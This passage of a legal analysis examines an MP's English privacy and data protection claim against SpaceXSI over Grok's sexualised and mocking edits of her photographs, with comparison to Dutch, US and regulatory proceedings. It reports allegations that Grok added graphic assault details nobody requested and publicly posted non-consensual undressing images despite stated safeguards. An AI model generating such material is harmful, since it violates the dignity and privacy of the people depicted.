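The images can be defended as mockery because Asato was a legislator campaigning to ban a kind of software, and people who disagreed used similar software to make fun of her. Putting the leading opponent of bikini edits into one is a crude joke with an obvious political target. Mühl used his painting to hit back at a party that had criticised him, and these users could say they were doing the same to a politician who had criticised them. Bikini edits had also become a running joke on X. Masnick and Bode describe how Musk asked Grok to put his own head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini, and replied "perfect" to the result. To argue that the harm was limited, SpaceXSI could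 quote Asato's own speech in Parliament in January, in which she said that AI had "stripped" her into a bikini but called this "much less than many victims have suffered", according to The Standard's *UK MP sues Musk's xAI over fake sexualised images*.

The case that the images were humiliation rather than satire starts with the fact that users made the same request about thousands of other women, most of whom had said nothing about AI. "Put her in a bikini" was no comment on those women's politics, and it is hard to see how it became one when users typed it under a picture of Asato. The only difference was that she had objected. Doing something to a woman because she has publicly asked people not to shows her that her objection doesn't count. Other women in politics could reasonably conclude that they will be treated the same way if they speak up. That would damage public debate, so Article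 10 values don't all favour the company. Musk's picture is a poor comparison, because he asked for it himself.

The descriptions could fit different users, or both could fit the same user. The court would need to look at what people wrote alongside each picture, which the press has not reported. A user who posted an argument about censorship with the image would be in a better position than one who only wanted to see Asato undressed.

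On what is known, the pictures with extremist symbols look like political abuse, which Article 10 generally protects from a privacy claim even when it is unfair. The assault video has the weakest claim to protection, because it is hard to think of a political point that required showing men preparing to assault her, and the counter-attack reasoning in *Vereinigung* can hardly cover an apparent threat. A court could decide either way on the bikini pictures. Asato seems to have the better argument, since the edits alter a real photograph to undress her and convey nothing about her views except that she holds them. However, a judge who thought swimwear trivial might find that the joke, though poor, deserved protection.

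### Whose expression it is

Any satire in these images was not SpaceXSI's idea, but that would not stop the company from relying on Article 10. *Artistic expression*, the European Court of Human Rights' note on its case law, explains that the right extends to people who give an artist the chance to exhibit. The applicant in *Vereinigung* was the gallery's association, not the artist, Mühl. A company that publishes its users' satire could claim the same protection.

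Galleries choose what to hang and accept responsibility for it, whereas Claims Journal reports that SpaceXSI already denies determining what users typed. SpaceXSI could consistently argue that users supplied the message and Grok only carried it, but it would then be defending the purposes of people who are not parties to the case and may never give evidence. If it claimed the pictures as its own expression, it would have to explain what a company selling a chatbot was trying to say about Asato. Moosavian regards a platform's purpose as purely commercial, and says that courts have routinely ranked commercial arguments below strong privacy rights.

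The satire argument is harder to make for the details that Grok allegedly added to the assault video, as reported by JURIST. If Asato proves that no user asked for those details, then no user intended them as satire, and a chatbot has no Article 10 rights of its own. Loucaides's approach considers only the effect on the observer, so it would avoid the need to identify an author. But it would be odd for SpaceXSI to rely on it, because he used it to conclude that the painting had no protection.

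The published account of the defence does not mention Article 10, satire or public interest. In the quoted passages, the company calls the images "fictitious and implausible" but does not call them comment or parody. The full document may well plead free expression as an alternative, since Reuters quoted only short passages and experienced media lawyers would be unlikely to leave it out. The judge would have to consider free expression anyway, because section 12 of the Human Rights Act requires courts to have particular regard to it before granting a remedy that might restrict it.

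If SpaceXSI has mostly avoided arguing that the pictures were satire, that is understandable, because it would have to explain the point of each one in public. The company may not want to do that for a picture of an MP whom its users undressed because she had asked them to stop. If it argues instead that the pictures were obviously fictitious, it only has to say that nobody believed them.

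## Whether fictitious images are personal data

If the judge accepts that no sensible viewer would have believed the pictures, Asato may lose her privacy claim over them and still win under data protection law, which does not require a reasonable expectation of privacy. She has to show that the pictures are personal data, that SpaceXSI was their controller, and that it broke a rule controllers must follow. It should be fairly easy to show that pictures of her are personal data, but SpaceXSI has a stronger basis for disputing that it was the controller.

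### Untrue information about a person

Article 4 of the UK GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The definition does not mention truth or secrecy. Asato's face identifies her, so SpaceXSI would have to argue that an invented scene is not "information", or does not "relate to" her.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has read "any information" and "relating to" too broadly for SpaceXSI's argument to work easily. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant wanted to see his marked exam script. The court held that "any information" includes opinions as well as facts, and that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. An examiner's opinion of a candidate is therefore the candidate's personal data, even if everyone who reads it disagrees. By the same reasoning, a Grok picture can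 relate to Asato even if nobody believes it is real, because it shows her face, users requested it to mock or undress her, and it affects her.

The EU's data protection authorities said in a joint opinion of 2007 that information need not be true or proven to be personal data, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, gives similar guidance about factually incorrect information. Neither was discussing obvious fakes. But when the ICO (2026) announced its investigation into Grok, it gave "the creation or use of synthetic or manipulated imagery involving real individuals" as an example of high-risk processing, without limiting this to convincing images. Jon Belcher, in *Deepfakes & data misuse*, also argues that deepfakes of real people fall squarely within British data protection law.

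SpaceXSI's best English authority would be *Durant v Financial Services Authority* (2003), in which the Court of Appeal took a narrower view of personal data. It looked for information that affected a person's privacy and either was biographical in a significant sense or had that person as its focus. An invented scene is hardly biographical, but Asato is the focus of these pictures. The same court also held in *Edem* (2014) that judges do not need the *Durant* test when information is obviously about someone.

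The accuracy principle in Article 5 also suggests that false information can be personal data. It requires controllers to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay, which would make little sense if data stopped being personal once they were false. But Asato may struggle to prove a breach of this principle. The Data Protection Act defines "inaccurate" as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", and SpaceXSI can argue that a picture everyone knows is invented asserts no fact and misleads nobody. This argument therefore has some force against a complaint about accuracy, but not against her complaints about consent and legal basis.

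### The photograph behind the picture

Even if a court decided that the invented part of an image was not information about Asato, the photograph Grok started from, which nobody says is fictitious, would still be her personal data. This is true even if she published it herself, because the law also protects information that is already public. Collecting, storing and altering the photograph all count as processing, so SpaceXSI needs a legal basis for using it whatever viewers think of the result. The same applies to the television interview used to make the assault video.

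To claim for misuse of the original photographs, Asato has to prove that Grok used real pictures of her, though she says SpaceXSI admits taking images from the internet. Most of her distress presumably came from the finished images. If those were not personal data, she would need to show that the misuse of the photographs caused her distress.

### Data about sex life

Under Article 9, a controller may not process special category data unless an exception applies. Special category data includes data about a person's health, political opinions, sex life or sexual orientation. One exception is the person's explicit consent. Another covers data the person has manifestly made public, but the photographs Asato published were not sexual.

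The leading decision on false sexual information is *Russmedia* (C-492/23), which the CJEU decided on 2 December 2025. In August 2018 someone anonymously posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace, falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services. It included her telephone number and photographs of her, used without her consent. Russmedia, which ran the site, removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), a Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court found for the company on the ground that it was merely a host. A higher court then asked the CJEU to interpret EU law.

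The CJEU held that the advertisement contained data about the woman's sex life. In paragraph 53 of the full judgment (*Russmedia Digital og Inform Media Press*, 2025, in Danish), it said that such data remain sensitive even when they are untrue and harmful. Lorna Woods notes in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (2025) that nobody suggested the photographs themselves were intimate. The false claim made the advertisement sensitive, much as the invented part of a Grok edit can turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual picture.

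SpaceXSI can point out that readers of the advertisement were supposed to believe it and might have called the number. The court did not have to consider a sexual invention that fooled nobody. But it read Article 9 broadly because, it said, processing such data can seriously interfere with private life, and it did not say that this interference depends on readers being deceived.

On this approach, the assault video is probably data about sex life because it shows preparation for a sexual attack. A bikini picture is harder to classify. Swimwear alone reveals little about anyone's sex life, but the request may show that the user wanted a sexual image. British authorities may also be less strict than the EU court. Lewis Silkin's *When an ad reveals too much* (2025), a law firm's note, says the ICO has taken a more relaxed approach to whether inferences about people count as special category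 data.

Asato's privacy claim over the pictures with extremist symbols is weak, but political opinions are also special category data, and false ones might be too. SpaceXSI could reply that Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions, and that a picture nobody believes reveals none. The article uses the wider word "concerning" for sex life, though the CJEU played down the difference in 2022. A judge would have good reason to accept SpaceXSI's reply, because otherwise a cartoonist who drew a politician wearing a rival party's badge might need the politician's explicit consent.

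The Data Protection Act has an exemption that could protect such a cartoonist. It covers journalistic, artistic and literary material where the controller reasonably believes that publication is in the public interest and that following the normal rule would be incompatible with the material's purpose. Korpisaari (2026), in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*, points out that Russmedia could not have used the EU's journalistic exemption while also claiming to be a neutral host. SpaceXSI would have similar difficulty claiming to have considered the public interest in pictures whose content it left to users.

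### The duties Asato relies on

JURIST reports that Asato's particulars cite five articles of the UK GDPR:

- Article 5 requires processing to be lawful, fair and transparent, and data to be accurate. Controllers must also be able to demonstrate that they comply, so SpaceXSI has to justify what it did.
- Article 6 requires a legal basis for any processing. Asato did not consent, so the company would probably rely on "legitimate interests", its own or its users', which fail if her rights outweigh them.
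- Article 9 restricts special category data.
- Article 21 lets a person object to processing based on legitimate interests. The controller must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Asato said publicly on 12 January that she had not consented, but a letter from her lawyers would be better evidence that she had objected to the company.
- Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into their systems, taking account of the risks, the available technology and the cost. By default, a system must not make personal data available to an unlimited number of people without the individual's intervention.

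Article 25 fits Asato's complaint about design particularly well, because Grok posted its edits of real people publicly by default. The article requires SpaceXSI to take appropriate precautions, and a viewer's ability to spot a fake does not count as one.

Viewers' disbelief matters more under Article 6. When the court weighs a user's interest in making a joke against Asato's rights, SpaceXSI can argue that an obvious fake does less harm. So the kitchen caricature could be lawful even if it is her personal data. SpaceXSI would find it much harder to justify processing special category data, because Article 9 has no general exception for legitimate interests.

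The privacy and data protection claims raise different legal questions here. SpaceXSI might owe Asato no duty under the privacy tort and still have had no legal basis for altering her photograph. A judge who had rejected the privacy claim might nonetheless be reluctant to let her win on another ground. In *Campbell*, the data protection claim depended on the privacy claim, but only because the parties had agreed that it should.

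### Who was the controller

SpaceXSI has reportedly answered that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". That may be true, but a company can be a controller without choosing that content, because Article 4 defines a controller as whoever, "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of processing.

Russmedia had no influence over the wording of the false advertisement and did not know that it was false. The CJEU nevertheless held that it was a controller together with the advertiser, because Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, its terms gave it wide rights to reuse them, and its website determined how they reached the public. In paragraph 74 the court said that an operator cannot escape responsibility as a controller by arguing that it did not determine an advertisement's content. SpaceXSI's point about prompts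 is very close to the argument the court rejected.

A company can control one data-processing operation without controlling the next. In *Fashion ID* (2019), a clothing retailer put a Facebook "Like" button on its website. The CJEU held that the retailer was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. The court in Asato's case should therefore consider each of Grok's operations separately.

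SpaceXSI decided to build the model and chose its training material. Users' prompts came later and are irrelevant here. Asato has to show that the training material included data about her, which is difficult because her lawyers know little about it. She may also find it hard to connect training to her distress, since a model can edit a photograph of someone who never appeared in its training data. Whether a finished model still contains personal data is disputed, and EU regulators said in December 2024 that it depends on the model.

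SpaceXSI's denial concerns only what users typed, so it does not cover any rewriting of their prompts by Grok. If Grok did add graphic details to requests, as Asato says the company admits, the company designed that process to serve its own product, which would be strong evidence of control.

SpaceXSI's best argument concerns the step of generating the image. The user chose Asato and decided what should happen to her picture, so the company could say that it was only a processor, which handles data on someone else's behalf and instructions. It might compare itself to the maker of photo-editing software, but a software maker does not normally receive the photographs that customers edit at home, whereas Grok received the requests and carried them out under rules the company had set. In mid-January, SpaceXSI restricted edits that undress people, which showed that it could decide which instructions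 Grok would follow. The user and the company could both be controllers, and *Russmedia* confirms that joint controllers need not make decisions together or bear equal responsibility.

Asato's case is strongest on the posting of the picture from Grok's account. In *Russmedia* the advertiser posted the advertisement himself, but here the company's own account published the picture. The public post also showed everyone reading the thread what Grok could do, at a time when X was selling image creation by subscription. A court could readily find that SpaceXSI had its own commercial purpose in publishing it. X may also be a controller, since it ran the network, but that would not relieve SpaceXSI of responsibility.

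### The force of Russmedia in England

*Russmedia* does not bind the High Court. Woods explains that under section 6(1) of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act, British courts may consider CJEU decisions made after 31 December 2020 but do not have to follow them. The High Court has some reason to follow *Russmedia* here, because the UK GDPR is the EU regulation as assimilated into English law, as the court noted in *Good Law Project Ltd v Reform UK Party Ltd*.

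Older CJEU decisions still bind the High Court, and much of *Russmedia* builds on them. *Nowak* supports Asato's broad reading of personal data and *Fashion ID* supports her on joint control, so she does not need *Russmedia* for either point. She needs it more to argue that false information about sex life keeps its special protection, and an English judge could reject that argument.

Lawyers also disagree about how far the ruling extends. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) says it can be read broadly or narrowly, and a commentary on LexBlog warns against drawing general conclusions from its specific facts. Korpisaari attributes the result to the plainly sensitive data, the obvious harm, the anonymous advertiser and the site's role in spreading the advertisement for its own commercial purposes. She thinks a platform with more limited rights over users' content might not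 be a joint controller. That qualification is less useful to a company whose chatbot makes the material than to sites that host other people's.

The CJEU also required marketplaces to identify sensitive advertisements before publishing them. They must refuse an advertisement unless the advertiser is the person it concerns or can show that person's explicit consent, or another exception applies. FRA's *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025), an EU agency's summary, quotes the court's view that a breach is very likely when the advertiser is someone else and can post anonymously. If an English court applied this to Grok, the chatbot could post a sexual edit of a real person only after checking who had asked for it and whether the person pictured had agreed.

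Russmedia could not rely on the EU rules that protect hosts from liability for what users upload. The British position may be different. Woods notes that an older Northern Irish case, *CG v Facebook*, suggested this protection could apply to data protection claims. But it covers information that a user supplies, and the user here may have supplied only a short request. SpaceXSI would have to persuade the court that a picture made by Grok was the user's information.

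### Compensation

Under Article 82, anyone who suffers damage because of a breach can claim compensation from the controller. In Britain, damage includes distress, but Asato has to prove that the breach caused it. In *Lloyd v Google*, the Supreme Court held that under an earlier Data Protection Act, losing control of personal data was not enough by itself for compensation. Law360's *Justices To Test Damages Threshold In Data Privacy Claims* reports that the same court has taken up the question of whether modest distress is enough. The answer could matter for the caricatures, but the distress Asato describes over the assault video is much more than modest.

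The CJEU held in 2025 that negative feelings can justify compensation if there is concrete evidence of them and their consequences. It also held that the seriousness of the controller's fault does not affect compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's review, *A summary of 2025's key CJEU data protection judgments*. If an English court followed the holding on fault, Asato might find it harder to obtain aggravated damages for SpaceXSI's conduct in a data protection claim than in a privacy claim.

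The company could repeat its point about prompts here. A controller does not have to pay if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Blaming the user is unlikely to meet that test if Grok added graphic details or published the result. If two controllers are responsible for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from either, so Asato would not have to find the anonymous users first.

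### The compliance order

Section 167 of the Data Protection Act allows a court to order a controller to take specified steps, or to stop doing something, if it has infringed the claimant's data protection rights. The court can choose whether to make an order, so Asato could prove a breach and still not get everything she wants. According to The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (2026), her solicitor Ravi Naik said that she wants the court to make the company's systems comply with the law if the company will not. SpaceXSI could answer that its restrictions already make its systems comply, but Reuters' tests in February would count against that answer unless the company has since fixed the problem.

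If ordered to delete the images, SpaceXSI could easily remove copies from its own systems, but it cannot delete copies that strangers saved. *Russmedia* requires websites to take appropriate measures against copying, but does not make them liable for every copy that others publish.

Stopping Grok from making images of Asato is technically harder. A filter on her name would miss a request under her photograph that used only the word "her". Recognising her face would work better, but SpaceXSI might have to keep a biometric template of it, which is special category data. She could consent to that, but it would be odd when she wants the company to hold less information about her. Korpisaari sees a similar paradox in *Russmedia*, because websites may have to collect more data about their users' identities to protect other people's privacy.

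To comply with the ban on training, SpaceXSI can exclude known pictures of Asato from future training data, but removing what an existing model has learned from them may require retraining it. Before ordering retraining, a judge would want evidence that the model had learned anything about her and that a less drastic measure would not protect her.

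## What courts and regulators have decided about Grok's images

As of early December 2026, no English court appears to have ruled on SpaceXSI's argument. Dutch and US judges have made orders in cases about Grok, but there is no sign that the company has put the argument to any of them. Their decisions are still useful to an English judge because they show what SpaceXSI has accepted elsewhere and how courts have treated fake images when nobody raised the argument.

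### The Amsterdam order

In February 2026 Offlimits sued SpaceXSI and the American and Irish companies that run X. It brought the case in Amsterdam, using a fast procedure in which a judge can make provisional orders without a full trial. It asked the court to stop Grok from undressing people in pictures without their express consent and from producing child sexual abuse material. It also asked that X stop offering Grok for as long as Grok did either. Offlimits did not ask for damages.

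According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), the companies said they shared both aims and pointed to their terms of use and to safeguards added on 4 and 20 January. On 6 March their lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok allowed such images. Three days later, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing. The companies answered that the version of Grok inside X had refused the same prompts when they tried them. This did not persuade the judge. The companies had also said that they could not technically guarantee full compliance, and their new safeguards apparently did not cover the separate Grok app.

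The judge ruled for Offlimits on 26 March. Under the order:

- SpaceXSI must not generate or distribute sexual images by means of a function that partly or wholly undresses people living in the Netherlands without their express consent.
- It must not produce or distribute child sexual abuse material, as Dutch law defines it, in the Netherlands.
- It must confirm to Offlimits in writing that it has complied, and explain how.
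- The Irish company must not offer Grok on X while Grok breaks either ban. For the American company, only the ban on undressing counts.
- Each of the three companies owes Offlimits €100,000 for every day or part of a day that it is in breach, up to €10 million.

The order took effect immediately, and the companies had to pay €2,226.57 in costs. No appeal appears to have been reported. Offlimits (2026) argued the next day that the ban in practice covers the whole world, because Grok does not check where the people in its pictures live. The order itself protects only residents of the Netherlands, so SpaceXSI could comply by identifying them, though that would be difficult.

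The judge based the undressing ban on the EU's GDPR. Nobody disputed that Grok had processed the man's personal data when it put his face in the video, or that it had not checked whether he consented. The judge provisionally concluded that the video infringed both his data protection rights and his privacy (*voorshands* in the Dutch original, Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding*, 2026).

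The judge never asked whether a viewer would have thought the video was real. Everyone in the courtroom knew it was fake, since Offlimits had submitted it to show what Grok could do. The ban has no exception for labelled or unconvincing images. It would probably cover a sexualised bikini edit of a Dutch politician, even if the edit appeared below a user's visible request for it, but not a picture that only added an extremist symbol.

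Fiction did matter to the judge's ban on child sexual abuse material. A picture of someone who does not exist need not involve anybody's personal data, so that ban rested on the general Dutch law of unlawful acts rather than data protection law. This distinction does not help SpaceXSI in London, because Asato is a real person and only the scenes are invented.

The judgment does not mention SpaceXSI arguing that fake images do not harm privacy. The company may still have argued this, because the judge summarised the parties' arguments only where they were relevant. But Offlimits had said in its summons that AI-generated images affect victims much as real ones do, because the people around the victims react in the same way. If SpaceXSI had disputed this, the judge would have had good reason to respond.

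The company argued that users generate the images and only use Grok as a tool, which is close to its point in London about users' prompts. The judge replied that a court can order a company to stop something even if the company denies liability for it. SpaceXSI was the right party to prevent the images because it controlled what Grok could do, and the judge did not need to decide whether it was liable for them alongside the users. An English judge could not make Asato's compliance order on quite the same basis, because section 167 requires the court to find an infringement of her data protection rights first.

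Some documents in the Dutch case may help Asato more than the ruling does. Offlimits quoted a part of SpaceXSI's privacy policy for people in Europe, including the United Kingdom, in which the company states that it "is the controller of your personal information". The Amsterdam judge relied on this policy when deciding that the court had jurisdiction. SpaceXSI can argue that "your" refers to Grok's users, not to people whose pictures others give it. Offlimits also quoted Grok's terms of service, under which users grant the company a permanent right to use and publish their content "for any purpose". Similarly broad rights were one reason the website in *Russmedia* was a controller.

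An English judge would probably give the order limited weight. It was provisional and does not bind English courts. The company conceded the point about personal data, so the court that made the order did not have to explain it. Offlimits was acting for a group of unnamed people, so the court did not have to assess one person's reasonable expectation of privacy, and it did not weigh freedom of expression in its judgment. Still, the relevant parts of the UK GDPR are very similar to the EU version, and the concession makes it awkward for SpaceXSI to argue in London that a fake made from a real person's photograph involves no personal data.

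The Amsterdam order may have more influence on the remedy. It bans one kind of edit and lets the company choose how to prevent it, which is a useful model for a judge who thinks a ban on all Grok images of Asato would go too far. The difficulty of perfect compliance did not sway the Amsterdam judge, who remarked that the companies would owe nothing if their safeguards worked as well as they said.

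### Doe v. X.AI

Four people are suing SpaceXSI in a federal court in San José, California, and want to represent a larger group. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) dates the complaint to 23 January. Three of the four are X users who say Grok altered their photographs in the first days of January and posted the results publicly, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). The fourth, known as South Carolina Roe, alleges that a relative used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child, though the resulting images did not appear on X.

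The plaintiffs wanted to keep their names out of the public court record. SpaceXSI objected that the case involved no compelling privacy interest, that anonymity would make its defence slower and more expensive, and that the public had an interest in knowing who was suing. It filed a separate motion to make Roe use her real name. Mealey's *Entities Behind Grok AI Contest Need For Pseudonymity In Deepfake Suit* (2026) reports that a June brief argued that naming one of the plaintiffs "does not implicate privacy concerns".

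This seems to be the closest the company has come in America to its London argument, but the reports do not say that it relied on the images being fake. It may only have meant that plaintiffs normally have to sue under their own names.

Judge P. Casey Pitts ruled on 30 July that the plaintiffs suing xAI could remain anonymous. internetcases' *Nudified deepfake victims in suit against xAI can remain anonymous* gives two reasons. The first was the risk of retaliation. Public critics of Grok's deepfakes had often been harassed, and anyone who learned the plaintiffs' names could use Grok to make more images of them. The second was that the claims were sensitive and highly personal. If the plaintiffs were named, strangers might seek out and view the images, which would make the harm much worse.

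The second reason is hard to reconcile with the idea that a known fake does not harm its subject. Anyone who looked for the images because of the lawsuit would know they were fake, since the plaintiffs are suing over fake images. The judge still thought that viewing them would add to the harm. The first reason resembles what happened to Asato, who condemned AI undressing and became a target within days.

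But this decision was about names in court documents, and the judge did not have to decide whether the images invaded anyone's privacy. The allegations also seem more serious than a claim over the pictures of Asato that stayed online, if those are mostly swimwear edits and caricatures. English courts have their own rules on anonymity, and Asato is suing under her own name. Her lawyers could quote the judge's reasoning about strangers viewing the images, but it would carry little authority.

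A ruling on whether the claims are legally sound would be more useful, but none appears to have been reported. At the end of July, SpaceXSI was asking the court to move the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. An American ruling on whether obvious fakes can invade privacy may not apply well to Asato's case, because American law divides privacy into several wrongs, including one for using a person's likeness for one's own benefit, and the First Amendment protects speech more strongly than Article 10 does.

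### St. Clair and the American states

Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued SpaceXSI in New York in January. She says Grok made sexual images of her, some from pictures taken when she was a child. The judge refused her an emergency order but told the company to explain why the court should not grant one, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026).

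Since then the two sides have mainly fought over where to hold the case. SpaceXSI sued St. Clair in Texas, saying that she broke its terms of service by suing in New York. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) reports that she called this "jurisdictional bullying". Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that in July a New York judge refused to delay moving her own case to Texas while she challenged the move in a higher court. None of these reported rulings depended on whether the images were believable, so they would not help an English judge assess the fictitiousness argument.

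Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico have also sued over Grok, but under other laws, and the courts in those cases are unlikely to decide anything about privacy in fictitious images.

### Minnesota's reasonable-person test

In another American case, SpaceXSI sued on 27 July to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that nudify people. Minnesota had passed the law in May, and it took effect five days after the company sued.

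Minnesota's law contains a test similar to the one SpaceXSI proposes in London. It applies to an image only if the image looks real enough to convince "a reasonable person" that the intimate body part it shows is the depicted person's own. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued that this wording exempts parody and satire, because nobody could reasonably take a parody as a statement of fact. SpaceXSI had complained that the law would cover satirical pictures such as, according to Gizmodo, an AI-generated picture of the politicians J. B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers.

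SpaceXSI could cite Minnesota's law as evidence that even legislators who wanted to stop nudification considered a reasonable person's belief relevant. But the test is whether the body seems to belong to the person, which a viewer could believe while knowing that the scene never happened. The test also concerns how realistic the image is, and the law applies to the tool that makes it, before anyone has written a caption. A photorealistic edit might therefore meet the test even if Grok posted it under a visible request.

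On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused X.AI's request for a temporary order blocking Minnesota's AI nudification ban, and on 4 September he refused a longer-lasting one. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the second ruling, in which he referred to the "undisputed harm" from nudification technology and the spread of "photorealistic sexualized images". He added that the company did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. MPR News (2026) reports that he also noted the financial and psychological harm to the people shown in them.

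The ruling is about photorealistic images in general, some of which deceive people, so it does not show that SpaceXSI admitted fake images cause harm even when viewers know they are fake. SpaceXSI also denies that sensible viewers would see the remaining pictures of Asato as realistic. It would still be fair to ask the company whether the pictures it left online are photorealistic and sexualised, because it did not contest the harm of such images in Minnesota.

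The ruling has almost no legal weight in England. The judge refused the order because the company had waited nearly three months to sue, had not shown irreparable harm, and had the weaker case on the balance of harms. He called the constitutional questions complex and left them for later. He did not decide whether the law exempts satire, as the state's lawyers argued.

### The regulators

None of the main regulators appears to have published a final decision on Grok's images. Their findings could matter a great deal, because they can demand internal documents that claimants rarely see early in a case.

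On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network. The Amsterdam District Court quoted the Commission's announcement that these risks "appear to have materialised" and had exposed people in the EU to "serious harm". The Commission gave manipulated sexually explicit images as an example of illegal content and did not limit this to images that deceive people. However, it was only explaining why it had opened a case, and the Act does not apply in Britain.

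By late February, according to Offlimits, regulators in Ireland, France, England, Spain and several countries outside Europe had also opened investigations. Three of these authorities could produce something relevant to Asato's claim:

- The Information Commissioner's Office is the most important, because it is applying British data protection law to SpaceXSI itself. A final decision that manipulated images of real people are personal data, whether or not they are convincing, would not bind the High Court, but a judge would take it seriously.
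- Ofcom, the British communications regulator, is concerned with X's duties to deal with illegal content under the Online Safety Act 2023. It may have to decide whether particular Grok pictures fall within the intimate image offences. A finding that they do would help Asato show that such pictures are harmful, but it would not decide whether she had a reasonable expectation of privacy.
- The Irish Data Protection Commission supervises X's Irish company under the EU version of the GDPR. If it found that Grok's edits were personal data even when obviously fake, an English judge could find the reasoning persuasive, since the British definition is almost identical.
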